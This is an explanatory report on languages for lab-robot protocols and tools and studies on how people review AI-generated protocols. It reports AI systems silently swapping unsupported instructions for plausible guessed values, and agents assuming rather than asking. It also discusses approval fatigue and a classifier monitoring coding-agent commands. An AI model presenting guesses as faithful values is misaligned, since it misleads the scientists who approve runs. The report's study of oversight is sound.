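Pagel and colleagues used ACRA to look for gaps in XDL. While ACRA's critic compared protocols with their sources, it also noted steps that XDL could not express. The team collected 350 of these and grouped them into 26 suggested features. Some need only a new attribute, such as a rate for heating or cooling. Others also need new hardware, such as automated thin-layer chromatography, a quick test of whether a reaction has finished.

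The list is useful to XDL's developers, but it doesn't show how often XDL lacks something a procedure needs, because the article doesn't report how many steps the critic examined. It also includes only the gaps that a language model flagged. The team also analysed common keywords from about 65 million procedures in Reaxys, a chemistry database. The critic's suggestions were much more specific, probably because a keyword like "cooling" can't show that the rate is missing.

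Before a new step can be used in XDL, the parser has to accept it, each robot's software has to define how to carry it out, and any new device needs its own control software.

### Approximations that look like ordinary steps

ACRA still had to produce protocols that the Chemputer could run, so it approximated some instructions:

| Published instruction | ACRA's version | What a reader of the XDL sees |
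|---|---|---|
| Adjust the pH, a measure of acidity | Add an estimated volume | An ordinary addition |
| Add dropwise | Transfer over 10 minutes | A definite time |
| Lift the flask halfway out of a 65 °C oil bath | Set the temperature to 50 °C | An ordinary temperature setting |

A chemist reading only the XDL probably couldn't tell that any of these was an approximation, because the numbers look as if they came from the published procedure.

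The estimated volume could cause the most trouble. Suppose a flask holds 100 mL of sodium hydroxide solution at 0.10 mol/L, and the procedure is to bring it to pH 7 with hydrochloric acid at 1.0 mol/L. The correct volume is 10 mL, and a small error makes a large difference:

| Acid added | Resulting pH |
|---|---|
| 9.5 mL | 11.7 |
| 10.0 mL | 7.0 |
| 10.5 mL | 2.3 |

Many reaction mixtures contain weak acids or bases that make the change in pH more gradual. Even so, the pH can determine whether a product stays in the water or moves into the organic solvent during an extraction. A chemist at the bench would add acid a little at a time and test the mixture.

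ACRA labeled the pH adjustment "not precisely executable", which a reviewer needs to know. However, the article discusses such labels as a way to plan new XDL features and doesn't describe showing them to someone who approves the protocol.

The sensor-based loops that Gahler and colleagues added to XDL could probably handle this step on a robot with a pH probe, but the reviewer would then have no total volume to compare with the size of the flask.

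The ten-minute transfer has a different cause. XDL can specify how fast to add a liquid, but "dropwise" doesn't give a rate. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* makes a similar point about "heat gently", which it says requires a decision about the science as well as the language. At about 20 drops per millilitre, adding 5 mL over ten minutes means 10 drops a minute. Adding 100 mL in the same time means 200 drops a minute, which is closer to a stream. A reviewer who knew the source said "dropwise" could object to the second rate, but the XDL alone gives no reason to.

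Pagel and colleagues think the lower temperature is consistent with the purpose of lifting the flask. But the temperature in a half-lifted flask depends on its shape, its contents and the room, so 50 °C is still a guess.

They conclude that ACRA's approximations are chemically reasonable in most cases, but they base this on only a few successful syntheses.

### Keeping the original wording

A language could reveal these approximations by storing the source's wording next to each value. Here is the pH step again, in a version of XDL with two extra attributes:

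```xml
<!-- Invented for illustration -->
<Add vessel="separator" reagent="hydrochloric acid" amount="10 mL"
     source_text="adjust to pH 7" match="approximate"/>
```

The compiler could then refuse to run the protocol until a chemist had confirmed every line marked "approximate".

Li and colleagues' LabCompiler already keeps the source sentence with each operation in its semantic graph. The graph leaves missing numbers out instead of inserting defaults, and it can include a name for a number that someone will supply during the run. A phrase such as "until clear" stays in words unless the protocol or the earlier repair stage supplies a number.

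The stored text comes from the repaired protocol. If the repair stage changed thirty extractions to three, the graph would show three, and a reviewer would have to open the separate repair record to find the original number.

Too many warnings would also be a problem. *Universal Workflow Language and Software Enables Geometric Learning* (2024), a preprint, presents the Universal Workflow Language, a format for procedures from any science. The language stores a procedure as a graph of steps, which its software can display as tables or plain text. When the developers transcribed protocols from three high-impact publications, they found 17 ambiguities and 30 missing parameters per 100 words.

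At that rate, a 200-word procedure would produce 94 warnings. Published methods leave out a lot, but the count also depends on how much detail the format requires, and a trained chemist could probably fill many of the gaps easily. Warnings would be more useful to a reviewer if they appeared only where the software has changed an instruction or supplied a value that could affect the result.

### How many words a language needs

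Most chemistry may need far fewer than XDL's 44 steps. *Robotic Modules for the Programmable Chemputation of Molecules and Materials* reports about 8,500 operations on the Chemputer using only 22 different steps, with code that covered 17 reactions. A chemist who learned those 22 steps could read the code for many reactions.

Pagel and colleagues' article doesn't give the size of the reduced XDL for the Opentrons OT-2. A chemist who already knows XDL has nothing new to learn in the reduced version, which is an advantage over a separate language for pipetting robots.

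Five of LabCompiler's 26 standard actions are ways of mixing: with a pipette, by vortexing (rapid shaking in a small circle), on an orbital shaker, with a stirrer, or by turning the container over by hand. A single "mix" action would shorten the list but lose differences that matter to a biologist. For example, vortexing can break long strands of DNA, while gently turning the tube over is much safer.

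A language can also have too few words to be easy to read. Bartley and colleagues explain that Autoprotocol, for example, describes pipette mixing as a series of liquid movements. If the robot draws the liquid up and releases it ten times, the reader has to recognise 20 movements as one mixing step. LabOP replaces such sequences with single operations.

LabOP also lets users add their own operations. In its plate-reader calibration, only 4 of the 11 activities belong to the language itself, and the other 7 come from libraries. Anyone can write a new library, so a laboratory that often tilts plates can add an operation for that. But a reviewer elsewhere may not know the new operation, or may use the same name for something slightly different.

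XDL can also split into dialects. Yoshikawa and colleagues added cloudiness to the version of XDL in CLAIRify's prompt. Their robot could use it, but a laboratory with the standard version would have needed to make the same addition.

Leaving a step to a person avoids much of this, if the language can specify that a person should do it. In Li and colleagues' comparison of published systems, LabOP and BPL explicitly support protocols that divide the work between people and machines. Li and colleagues found no explicit report of such support in the 2020 XDL paper.

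### Who maintains the languages

A laboratory that trains its staff to review protocols in one language will want to know who can change it:

| Language | Maintainer | Terms of use | Known use or involvement outside the founding group |
|---|---|---|---|
| XDL | Cronin's group in Glasgow | Public source code, with no licence named in the readme | University of Toronto |
| Autoprotocol | Strateos, whose current activity is unclear | Python library free to download | Amgen, as a customer; LabOP, which adapts its operations |
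| LabOP | Bioprotocols, an open community | Free and open | Several organisations helped found it |
| BPL | Bota Biosciences | MIT licence | None named in the company's announcement |
| Culsma | Brodin's laboratory | Apache 2.0 licence | None named on the software page |

The papers and project pages used for this table don't report how many laboratories use each language, so the languages can't be ranked by adoption. Rohrbach and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was no open standard for coding chemical procedures. Three years later, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* still found no universally adopted standard, and listed uneven uptake among the obstacles to exchanging protocols in languages like XDL.

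XDL has the clearest record of independent use, because the Toronto team built CLAIRify and Organa around it. Chemify also builds hardware that uses XDL, but it is Cronin's company, so this is weak evidence of independent demand. DCVC, an investor in Chemify, compares XDL's intended role to that of HTML, but competing browser makers work together on HTML. The Cronin Group asks anyone who wants to change XDL to agree on the change with its maintainers first, which is normal for a software project but leaves one research group in charge.

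LabOP is the most openly run of the languages. It grew out of a US defence research programme in which more than 100 researchers at over 20 organisations had trouble sharing protocols. Bioprotocols invites anyone to join its weekly video meetings and accepts donations. The project is still small, and its code repository, Bioprotocols' *LabOP*, lists ten contributors. In 2023, Bartley and colleagues said they aimed to use LabOP in ongoing collaborations between laboratories in the near future. Hundreds of laboratories have run the calibration they use as an example, but not necessarily with LabOP.

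BPL is part of a commercial platform, which gives Bota Biosciences a reason to keep developing it. If the company stopped, the MIT licence would let others continue from the public code, but it would also let them create a version that Bota's compiler doesn't accept.

Culsma's licence gives similar freedom, and its developers released version 1.0.11 in November 2026. But the support policy excludes broad feature requests and help with custom integration. A laboratory that needs a missing operation might have to add it to its own copy, and protocols that use it might not run anywhere else.

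### Standards for talking to devices

Some standards have a different purpose, such as SiLA 2 (Standardization in Lab Automation), which defines how software finds an instrument on a network, sends it commands and receives the results. The Python library in *PyLabRobot* gives programmers one interface for several makes of pipetting robot. These robots have similar basic operations, but their manufacturers use incompatible software.

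Both make it easier to write a compiler, because the programmer doesn't have to learn a new set of commands for every machine. But a biologist can't use them to check whether the experiment is right. A plate reader given a SiLA 2 command to measure at 450 nm will do so even if the assay needs 600 nm.

### One language or several

A common language would save a lot of work. Translating five languages directly into commands for six robots takes 5 × 6, or 30, translators. With one shared form between the languages and the robots, 5 + 6, or 11, would be enough. Laboratories could also share checks more easily. For example, every laboratory that writes reflux temperatures in the same way could use the same program to compare them with boiling points. Reviewers would get more practice, since they would see the same few dozen operations wherever they worked.

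A general language may leave out details that a specialised check needs. Setty and colleagues give as one example the Bradford assay, a colour test for protein, in which the robot should pipette the reference samples from weakest to strongest.

The order of the samples matters if the robot reuses a tip. If the tip carries 1 µL of a 2 mg/mL sample into 100 µL of a 0.1 mg/mL sample, the weaker sample becomes about 19 per cent too concentrated. In the opposite direction, the same 1 µL makes the stronger sample only about 1 per cent too dilute. A program can check this only if the protocol records the order of the samples and when the robot changes tips, but a synthetic chemist would have little use for a record of tip changes.

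*Towards autonomous biology* argues that earlier languages sacrificed one quality for another, such as portability for standardisation. BPL requires units and physical forms, which lets its compiler reject more errors but makes its protocols harder to write.

For human review, one language per field would probably bring most of the benefit of a universal standard, because a scientist who approves protein assays rarely has to approve a chemical synthesis. Biology is still far from having a single language. A biologist who moves between laboratories could encounter Autoprotocol, LabOP, BPL or Culsma, and skill in reading one would only partly carry over to the others.

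## Tools that help a person read and correct a generated protocol

A good screen can partly make up for a reviewer's inexperience with a language. A biologist who has used Autoprotocol for years would find Culsma easier to read beside the written procedure or a drawing of the plate. Even a chemist who knows XDL well can't find a missing step by reading the XDL alone. The screen's usefulness therefore depends on what it shows, what the reviewer can compare the protocol with, and what the reviewer can change.

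Most research on generating XDL has tried to improve the automatic translation. *A framework for reviewing the results of automated conversion* (Machi, Akiyama and colleagues, 2024) focuses instead on the person who corrects the result. The team, at Hokkaido University in Japan, built a screen for checking XDL against the published procedure.

### Two drafts beside the source

The reviewer pastes a procedure into a box at the top of the screen and uses three panels below it:

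- The left panel shows the procedure with its words marked up. ChemBERT, a small language model trained on chemistry texts, labels the actions, substances, times and temperatures, and links each action to the details that belong to it. The reviewer can correct the labels and links.
- The middle panel contains an XDL draft that fixed rules produce from this markup.
- The right panel contains a second draft from CLAIRify, which Machi and colleagues ran with GPT-4o instead of the original GPT-3.5.

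The reviewer chooses the better draft, edits it, and looks at the other one when something seems wrong.

The marked-up text is most useful when both drafts omit the same step. Suppose the procedure begins by flushing a flask with nitrogen and neither draft includes that step. Comparing the drafts wouldn't reveal the omission, but "flushed" would still stand out in the left panel as an action with no matching line of XDL.

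However, the middle draft depends on the markup, so a mistake in the markup affects both panels. In one procedure, ChemBERT failed to label two of the substances, so the rules produced no line for either. CLAIRify works from the text itself, and its draft included both substances but not their amounts.

The screen handles only the synthesis part of a procedure. Machi and colleagues left out purification and analysis because those steps vary widely and depend on the equipment. A reviewer would therefore get no help with the repeated washes that CLAIRify merged, or with the thirty extractions that ACRA changed to three.

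### How often the right answer was on the screen

For their experiment, Machi and colleagues took six procedures from *Organic Syntheses*. Two organic chemists and an information scientist on the team wrote a correct XDL version of each. Together, the XDL versions contained 65 actions that the original procedures state explicitly.

The team then counted how many of the 65 actions each draft contained, and how many of those had every detail right. For example, if the correct line adds 1.0 mL of water, a draft line that adds 2.0 mL counts as containing the action but not as having every detail right.

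| Drafts on the screen | Actions found, of 65 | All details right |
|---|---|---|
| SynthReader | 34 | 22 |
| Rules with automatic markup | 41 | 28 |
| Rules with markup checked by people | 50 | 31 |
| CLAIRify | 60 | 38 |
| CLAIRify and SynthReader | 60 | 45 |
| CLAIRify and rules with automatic markup | 60 | 48 |
| CLAIRify and rules with markup checked by people | 60 | 49 |

CLAIRify found nearly all the actions but often left out their details. It did so consistently in two of the six procedures, and one draft listed seven reagents without any amounts. A likely cause, identified in Machi's doctoral thesis *A Framework for Extraction of Structured Organic Synthesis Procedures from the Literature* (2025), is that the description of XDL in CLAIRify's prompt doesn't mention that an addition needs a mass, amount or volume. A laboratory could fix this by adding the requirement to the prompt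 and the verifier.

These figures count only whether a correct answer was somewhere on the screen. Machi and colleagues did not time any reviewers or test whether they would choose the correct line. The totals do show how many choices a reviewer would face, though. With CLAIRify and the best rule-based draft, the number of actions that both got exactly right is:

38 + 31 − 49 = 20

The other 45 actions divide as follows:

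| What the reviewer would see | Actions |
|---|---|
| CLAIRify's line is right and the rule-based line is wrong or missing | 18 |
| The rule-based line is right and CLAIRify's is wrong or missing | 11 |
| Neither draft has a fully correct line | 16 |

The reviewer would have to choose between the drafts for 29 actions. The choice is easy if one draft gives 40 mL and the other gives no volume, because the reviewer can confirm the 40 mL in the text in the left panel. It takes more care if the drafts give different volumes.

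For the last 16, the reviewer would have to correct a line or write a new one. Five of them appear in neither draft: two liquid-handling steps, two steps involving an inert gas, and one stirring step. *Supplementary Information for "A Framework for Reviewing the Results of Automated Conversion"* (Machi, Akiyama and colleagues, 2024) breaks the results down by type of action.

Correcting the markup by hand raised the total only from 48 to 49 when CLAIRify's draft was already on the screen. The breakdown in the supplement adds up to 49 in both cases, so there may have been no gain at all. A reviewer in a hurry could probably skip the markup and edit the XDL directly. The corrected markup would still be useful for training a better version of ChemBERT, as Machi and colleagues suggest.

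Even a line the team scored as exactly right might need correcting. The team accepted addition steps that were missing the instruction "dropwise" and ignored steps that turn off stirring or heating. They also didn't count invented steps, which a reviewer would have to find and delete.

In *文献からの有機合成手順の自動抽出と専門家によるその結果の編集作業を支援する枠組み*, a conference paper in Japanese, Machi, Akiyama and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they tested only six procedures. They add that the only evidence so far that the markup helps is experts' comments that a clear visual presentation makes a procedure easier to understand. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably leave out fewer amounts, so a second draft may now add less than it did in this test.

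### What the reviewer has to watch

Machi and colleagues list several places where a reviewer needs to be careful:

- *Vessels:* The rules put almost everything in a single vessel called `reactor`, so the reviewer has to check every vessel when a procedure uses more than one.
- *Details copied between drafts:* In one example, the rule-based draft uses `reactor` and CLAIRify's uses `round_bottom_flask_500mL`. If the reviewer copies a line from one draft to the other, the vessel's name has to change too, or the hardware section needs a new entry.
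- *Undeclared reagents:* A copied line may also use a reagent that the other draft's reagents section doesn't list.
- *Implied stirring:* Chemists often write that they added several substances and don't mention stirring the mixture.

CLAIRify's verifier can find undeclared vessels and reagents, so the screen could run it again after each edit. But if a protocol implies stirring without stating it, a chemist has to decide whether the mixture needs stirring and for how long, which depends on the substances. Table salt dissolves in water within minutes, while a waxy solid may take hours.

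The six procedures had 12 of these implied actions. CLAIRify supplied six, and the new rule-based system supplied none, because it converts only words that appear in the text. SynthReader has rules for adding stirring, and together with CLAIRify it supplied seven. The marked-up source can't help with the rest, because it contains no words for those actions.

The rules also replace some vague words with fixed numbers. According to the supplement, "room temperature" becomes 25 °C, "overnight" becomes 16 hours and "vigorous" stirring becomes 500 revolutions per minute. A reviewer can find the word "overnight" in the left panel, but only if they think to look for it.

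### BioCoder: the protocol in English

BioCoder, the biology language from 2010, lets people read a protocol without seeing its code. Someone writes the protocol in C++, and the software prints it as numbered steps in English, with a diagram of how the steps depend on each other.

To test BioCoder's printed text, its developers rewrote a laboratory's protocol for extracting and copying plant DNA, which takes about a week, as 225 BioCoder instructions. An undergraduate who had never worked with plant DNA then carried it out with the printed text as her only written guide. Her supervising professor judged the results comparable to those of earlier interns who had used the original protocol. She could also ask a mentor for help, and she asked about equipment, the reasons for certain reagents and what results to expect, but not about what the steps meant.

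This is good evidence that the English was clear and complete, but much weaker evidence about review, because the student was following the protocol, not checking it. If the text had called for 20 µL instead of 50 µL, she would probably have used 20 µL.

The developers also asked experts to compare the printed text of seven protocols with the originals, and the experts judged all seven complete and faithful. That is closer to what a reviewer does, but the test had no planted mistakes.

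Clear English can hide a problem in a protocol. BioCoder lets a programmer include comments, such as a warning not to shake a tube too hard, which appear in the English but which a robot would ignore. The developers report that one of two biology students who tried writing protocols in BioCoder entered a centrifuge step as a comment. A person reading the English would probably still have spun the tube, but a robot would have skipped the step. A reviewer therefore needs to see which sentences the robot will act on.

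BioCoder also shortens the English by leaving out a tube's name when it seems obvious. But a volume-tracking program found that both students' versions of one procedure, and the developers' own, could keep using a tube after an optional step had emptied it. A reviewer can't notice such a mistake if the text leaves out the tube's name.

A reviewer may also misread the source. One laboratory's protocol included the instruction "repeat the extraction", which could mean going back to step 3 or step 4. Most of the biologists the developers asked chose step 4, but the author had meant step 3. BioCoder makes the writer choose a step, and the printed protocol shows that choice. Most reviewers would still have approved the wrong step, and only asking the author would have settled it.

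### Drawing the steps

A picture may be easier to check than text for someone who doesn't program. *Wet Lab Accelerator* (Bates, Berliner and colleagues, 2017) describes a website from the software company Autodesk where biologists built protocols by dragging operations into a list. Each operation showed its containers in different colours, and the user selected wells on a picture of the plate. The site highlighted any missing information before the run and then converted the protocol to Autoprotocol.

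This suits plate experiments well. If a protocol fills 95 of 96 wells, the empty well shows up as a gap in the picture, which is much easier to see than a missing block of Autoprotocol. Repeated steps are also easier to read, because the site could show a group of operations once with the number of repeats.

Bates and colleagues compare a drawn protocol with the 13 lines of Python that produce the same Autoprotocol, and write that the drawing is easy to read without coding experience. They used the tool to run one simple experiment with bacteria, but do not report testing how well other biologists could read the drawings. Autodesk has since ended the tool's public preview and released it as open source.

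Opentrons' *Protocol Visualization* describes a newer tool for the company's Flex robot that works directly from the robot code. The tool lists the steps on the left, shows the robot's deck in the middle, and gives details such as the volume in a well on the right. Opentrons (2026) announced it in March as an "inspection layer" for AI-generated protocols.

A picture of the tip rack could reveal mistakes like the reused tip in the blue dye example, because it would show that only one tip had left the rack. A biologist could notice this without knowing what `new_tip="once"` means.

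At one second per step, the display would take 50 minutes to show a run with 3,000 steps. A programmer can shorten this by grouping the steps under headings. Opentrons recommends labelling the liquids in Python protocols so that changes on the deck are visible. A language model could add the headings and labels, but a wrong label would mislead the reviewer.

Opentrons' description doesn't mention a place for the written procedure. A biologist could watch the whole run go smoothly without noticing that it leaves out a second wash the procedure called for.

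### Editing a diagram or asking for changes

*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) presents an AI agent that writes protocols for the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), software that coordinates laboratory instruments. The interface combines a chat window with a diagram that shows the protocol as boxes joined by lines. The scientist can ask the agent for a change or edit the diagram directly, and both methods update the same protocol. The agent needs the scientist's approval before it does anything that changes the system, such as submitting a run.

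The agent produced a correct protocol on the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials that used four short requests for mixing colours in a simulated laboratory. Across all the tests, most of its errors came from making assumptions instead of asking. In one case, it assumed that a balance didn't need zeroing before weighing a vial. This error would be hard to spot in a diagram, because the weighing step looks the same whether or not the balance has been zeroed.

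The agent can ask up to ten questions with suggested answers. When the team requested a crystallisation experiment without stating its goals, the agent at first assumed that only yield mattered, but the laboratory's own version also measured purity and the removal of impurities. In tests with the question tool, the agent asked about the missing goals. Asking before the protocol is written is probably better than warning afterwards, because the scientist doesn't yet have a plausible protocol to accept.

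Angelopoulos and colleagues also calculated that the agent cut the clicks and keystrokes needed to create the crystallisation protocol from about 3,800 to 140. That would save a lot of work, but some of that work moves to the review. A scientist who enters every setting by hand has to think about each one at least briefly, while a scientist who uses the agent may see many of them for the first time in the finished diagram. The team leaves a study with laboratory scientists to future work.

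### One step in a better view

The best features of these tools would work well together on one screen, which should keep the original procedure beside the protocol, mark any differences, and flag every value the software guessed. Here is an invented example for one sentence about growing alum crystals: "Dissolve the alum (12 g) in hot water (60 mL) with vigorous stirring, then leave covered overnight at room temperature."

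| Written procedure | Generated protocol | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Alum (12 g) | 12 g of alum | None |
| Water (60 mL) | 50 mL of water | Changed to fit the vessel |
| Hot | 80 °C | Guessed by the model |
| Vigorous stirring | 500 revolutions per minute | Laboratory's standard value |
| | Stir for 10 minutes | Added by the model |
| Covered | | Missing |
| Overnight | 16 hours | Laboratory's standard value |
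| At room temperature | 25 °C | Laboratory's standard value |

The empty cells are important because they show what the model added or left out. Someone reading only the right-hand text would see a sensible recipe and probably wouldn't think about a lid. Without one, water would evaporate overnight and the crystals would grow differently.

Seven of the eight rows have a flag, which would be tiring in a long protocol. But a chemist can approve the laboratory's standard values once, and the screen can then show them in a paler colour unless an experiment needs different ones. That leaves four decisions: the smaller volume of water, the 80 °C, the ten minutes of stirring and the missing cover.

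The software could record each change when it makes it, as Li and colleagues' LabCompiler does for its repairs. A simple program could also find many guesses afterwards by looking for numbers that don't appear in the source. In this example, it would find all six: 50, 80, 500, 10, 16 and 25. It would miss a guess that matched another number in the source, such as 12 minutes of stirring, and it would wrongly flag 0.06 L if the protocol gave 60 mL that way.

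The flags have to be accurate. *HoT* (2025) reports that highlights help people check a language model's answers faster, but it also cites earlier evidence that poor highlights make readers less accurate. People may also see a warning and not act on it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), showing 26 researchers the evidence for each claim in a model's text lowered their trust in the text but did not change how they edited it.

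## Whether reviewing a protocol beats reviewing robot code

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which scientists reviewed the same experiments as protocols and as robot code, measuring how long they took and how many mistakes they caught. The nearest laboratory studies cover only part of that comparison. CLAIRify's ten chemists chose between two XDL drafts. Machi and colleagues counted how often a correct line appeared on the screen, but didn't test whether a reviewer would pick it. Darvish and colleagues had experimental chemists run an electrochemistry experiment by hand, request it from Organa in writing and in speech, and spell out every step as CLAIRify would require. The chemists' answers to usability questionnaires help in choosing how to give a robot instructions, but not in predicting how well anyone would check those instructions.

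XDL and Autoprotocol are domain-specific languages, designed for one kind of work, while Python is general-purpose. Several programming research groups have tested which kind of language people read faster and more accurately.

### Reading for understanding

The participants most like bench scientists were ecologists. In *Effectiveness and efficiency of a domain-specific language for high-performance marine ecosystem simulation*, Johanson and Hasselbring (2017) tested them with a language for simulating marine ecosystems and with C++, a general-purpose language. Depending on the task, the ecologists scored 61 to 63 per cent higher with the specialised language and spent 31 to 56 per cent less time. In a two-page summary, *Empirical Evaluation of a Domain-Specific Language for High-Performance Marine Ecosystem Simulation* (2018), Johanson and Hasselbring point out that many earlier experiments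 used students, whereas the ecologists were professionals, often with no specific training in programming.

A cell biologist reading an OT-2 script is in a similar position. But Johanson and Hasselbring designed the better-performing language themselves and simplified the tasks. C++ is also harder for a beginner to read than the short Python scripts that drive many pipetting robots, so the gap would probably be smaller for robot code.

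Python was the comparison for Heltweg, Schwarz and Riehle (2025), in *Can a domain-specific language improve program structure comprehension of data pipelines?* They gave 57 master's students two programs that download and clean up data, one in Python and one in Jayvee, a language for this purpose. Each student read the code and then dragged the steps it performs into order, leaving out decoys. The score was:

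correctness = (steps sorted correctly − swaps needed to fix the order) ÷ steps available

A student who sorted all ten available steps correctly but needed two swaps would score 0.8. The median score was 1.0 with Jayvee and 0.92 with Python, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). A score of 0.92 is about one mistake in a list of 12 steps. The median times were 252 seconds with Jayvee and 234 with Python, too close to show which was faster.

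This task resembles checking a protocol for a missing wash or for steps in the wrong order. It is less like spotting an incubation at 4 °C that should be at 37 °C, because a student could get full marks without looking at any values. Some students liked Jayvee because an overview at the top of the file let them skip the details. A reviewer who did that with a protocol could miss the wrong temperature.

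The students also rated the two languages equally easy to understand, although they were more accurate with one of them. In *Readability of Domain-Specific Languages*, Klanten, Hanenberg and colleagues (2024) found a bigger mismatch between opinion and performance. Students at their university often complained that inference rules, a compact notation for describing programming languages, were needlessly complicated, but 12 students who worked through 64 tasks took almost twice as long and made more errors with the equivalent Java code. Chemists' opinions of how easy XDL is to read are therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they read it.

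### Finding the program that makes no sense

Tomaž Kosar's group at the University of Maribor ran the longest series of these experiments. *Influence of domain-specific notation to program understanding* (Kosar, Mernik and colleagues, 2009) compared DOT, a language for drawing diagrams of boxes and arrows, with a C library for the same task. *Comparing General-Purpose and Domain-Specific Languages* (Kosar, Oliveira and colleagues, 2010) compared XAML, a language for laying out windows and buttons, with a C# library. XAML is especially relevant here because, like XDL, it is a form of XML.

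Both questionnaires covered reading, understanding and changing programs. One type of question was much closer to reviewing than the others, because it asked students to find a program or statement that obeyed the rules of the language but made no sense:

| Task | Specialised language | General-purpose language |
|---|---|---|
| DOT or C: changing a program | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| DOT or C: finding the senseless program | 44.6% | 20.8% |
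| XAML or C#: all questions | 64.3% | 43.4% |
| XAML or C#: finding senseless statements | 35.1% | 38.6% |

In the DOT experiment's senseless-program question, every program ran, but one drew an incorrect diagram. Students chose from five options, so guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time. They did no better than guessing with C and much better with DOT, but even with DOT they found the faulty program less than half the time.

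The XAML result is less encouraging for XDL. Students did better with XAML on ten of the 11 types of question, all except the one about senseless statements. Kosar and colleagues attribute this exception to the students' greater experience with C#. That may be right, but the students did better with XAML on the other ten types despite the same inexperience. With only 35 students in the analysis, the 3.4-point gap is best read as no difference.

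XML may be part of the problem. *A Pilot Study of a Human-Readable Robotic Process Automation Language* (Gago, Jablonski and colleagues, 2023) compared descriptions of three office procedures for software robots, which automate tasks such as data entry. The commercial XML-based formats were less concise and less readable than the team's own language. The study was small and exploratory, and the team had an interest in the result, but a laboratory that uses XDL could easily avoid the issue by showing reviewers each step as an English sentence, as ChemIDE does.

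Students finished the DOT questions in 54 minutes on average and the C questions in 77, though the two questionnaires used different diagrams, so the times aren't perfectly comparable. DOT was faster partly because its code is shorter. One diagram took 7 lines in DOT and 22 in C. The same advantage may not exist in biology, where Autoprotocol can need 672 lines for a plate that a pipetting script fills with one command.

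Kosar, Mernik and Carver (2012), in *Program comprehension of domain-specific and general-purpose languages*, combined three such experiments and found that people were more accurate and more efficient with the specialised languages. The group then repeated the work, but participants read the programs in a code editor instead of on paper, and each person saw only one kind of language. They found the same advantage. Wilson (2021), reviewing the replication in *Program Comprehension of Domain-Specific and General-Purpose Languages*, argues that the burden of proof is now on sceptics, although he would like to see well-designed languages compared with badly designed ones.

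Wilson has a good point about understanding a program, but approving a robot run involves a further problem that none of these experiments included. Students given the DOT program were asked only about the program itself. A chemist who understands the XDL perfectly may still not know that the compiler adds water under the filter plate.

### How fast a reviewer can go

Reviewers who read too quickly miss more defects. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two data sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had recorded their own reviews. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. An article on the software site CM Crossroads, drawing on another large set of reviews, recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, at less than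 500 lines an hour.

At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line. Rohrbach and colleagues' average procedure has 20 XDL steps, which would take 6 minutes to review, and 266 compiled operations, which would take 80 minutes. A full plate in Autoprotocol has 672 lines, which is well over the 400-line limit and would take nearly three and a half hours.

These times are only a rough guide because lines differ so much. The dye transfer that used one tip for 17 wells was a single line of Python, and 18 seconds might not be enough to work out what `[:17]` and `new_tip="once"` do. Developers in Kemerer and Paulk's data also knew what each program was for because they had written it, while a scientist checking a model's work has to figure that out first.

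Even so, the difference between 6 and 80 minutes could matter more than any difference in readability. Few chemists would spend 80 minutes approving a routine synthesis, so most would skim the compiled commands and catch fewer errors than a careful reader could.

### Approving by habit

People can also stop reading altogether. In manual mode, Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when users have to approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention.

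Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people reject dangerous commands when reviewing permission requests. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation was about permissions. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

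An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also gives the overlap, which shows how much the testers would have added to the classifier:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, or about 5 per cent, which was less than half their overall catch rate. A laboratory should expect a similar drop wherever people and software catch the same kinds of error. If a verifier already finds the obvious mistakes, a reviewer's record on obvious mistakes doesn't show how many more the reviewer would catch.

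The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a chemist with expensive samples would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic mode was safe. The result is still a strong reason not to ask a scientist to approve a run one robot command at a time.

Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are more favourable to protocols. Users reject 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action, but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts. A protocol is much more like a plan, because it arrives once per experiment and describes the whole job in terms the reader cares about. But the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because nobody planted errors in the plans and a user might reject a good plan after changing their mind.

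Automatic checks could make protocol review more monotonous too. If one protocol in ten contains an error, a reviewer has a 12 per cent chance of seeing 20 correct ones in a row. If better checks reduce the error rate to one in a hundred, the chance rises to 82 per cent. The reviewer may then approve dozens of protocols before a bad one appears.

A protocol's tidy appearance and a passed validity check probably add to the problem. The CLAIRify protocol with the ornithine in the wrong place was only four lines long, and experts had picked it as a success. That case doesn't show how a green "valid XDL" tick affects a chemist's attention, but a laboratory could test this fairly easily by showing the tick to only half of its reviewers.

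### Counting the errors that remain

Protocol review has an advantage in readability and a disadvantage in what it leaves out of view. Four quantities are enough to compare them:

- *s* is the average number of errors per protocol that a reader could see in the protocol.
- *h* is the average number introduced below the protocol, during translation into robot code, that survive the automatic checks.
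- *p* is the share of visible errors that a reader catches in the protocol.
- *c* is the share of errors that a reader catches in the robot code.

Someone who reads the protocol misses some of the visible errors and all of the hidden ones. Someone who reads the code has a chance of catching both kinds, but a smaller chance of catching the visible ones. The errors that reach the robot are:

protocol review: s(1 − p) + h

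code review: (s + h)(1 − c)

Multiplying these out and cancelling shows that protocol review leaves fewer errors when:

s(p − c) > hc

The left side is what the reader gains from the clearer text, and the right side is what the reader would have caught by looking at the code. For an illustration, suppose that 1,000 protocols contain 100 visible errors (s = 0.10), and that readers catch 80 per cent of errors in a protocol and 60 per cent in code. These numbers are invented, as are the two values of h:

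| Hidden errors per 1,000 protocols | Left after protocol review | Left after code review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (h = 0.01) | 30 | 44 |
| 50 (h = 0.05) | 70 | 60 |

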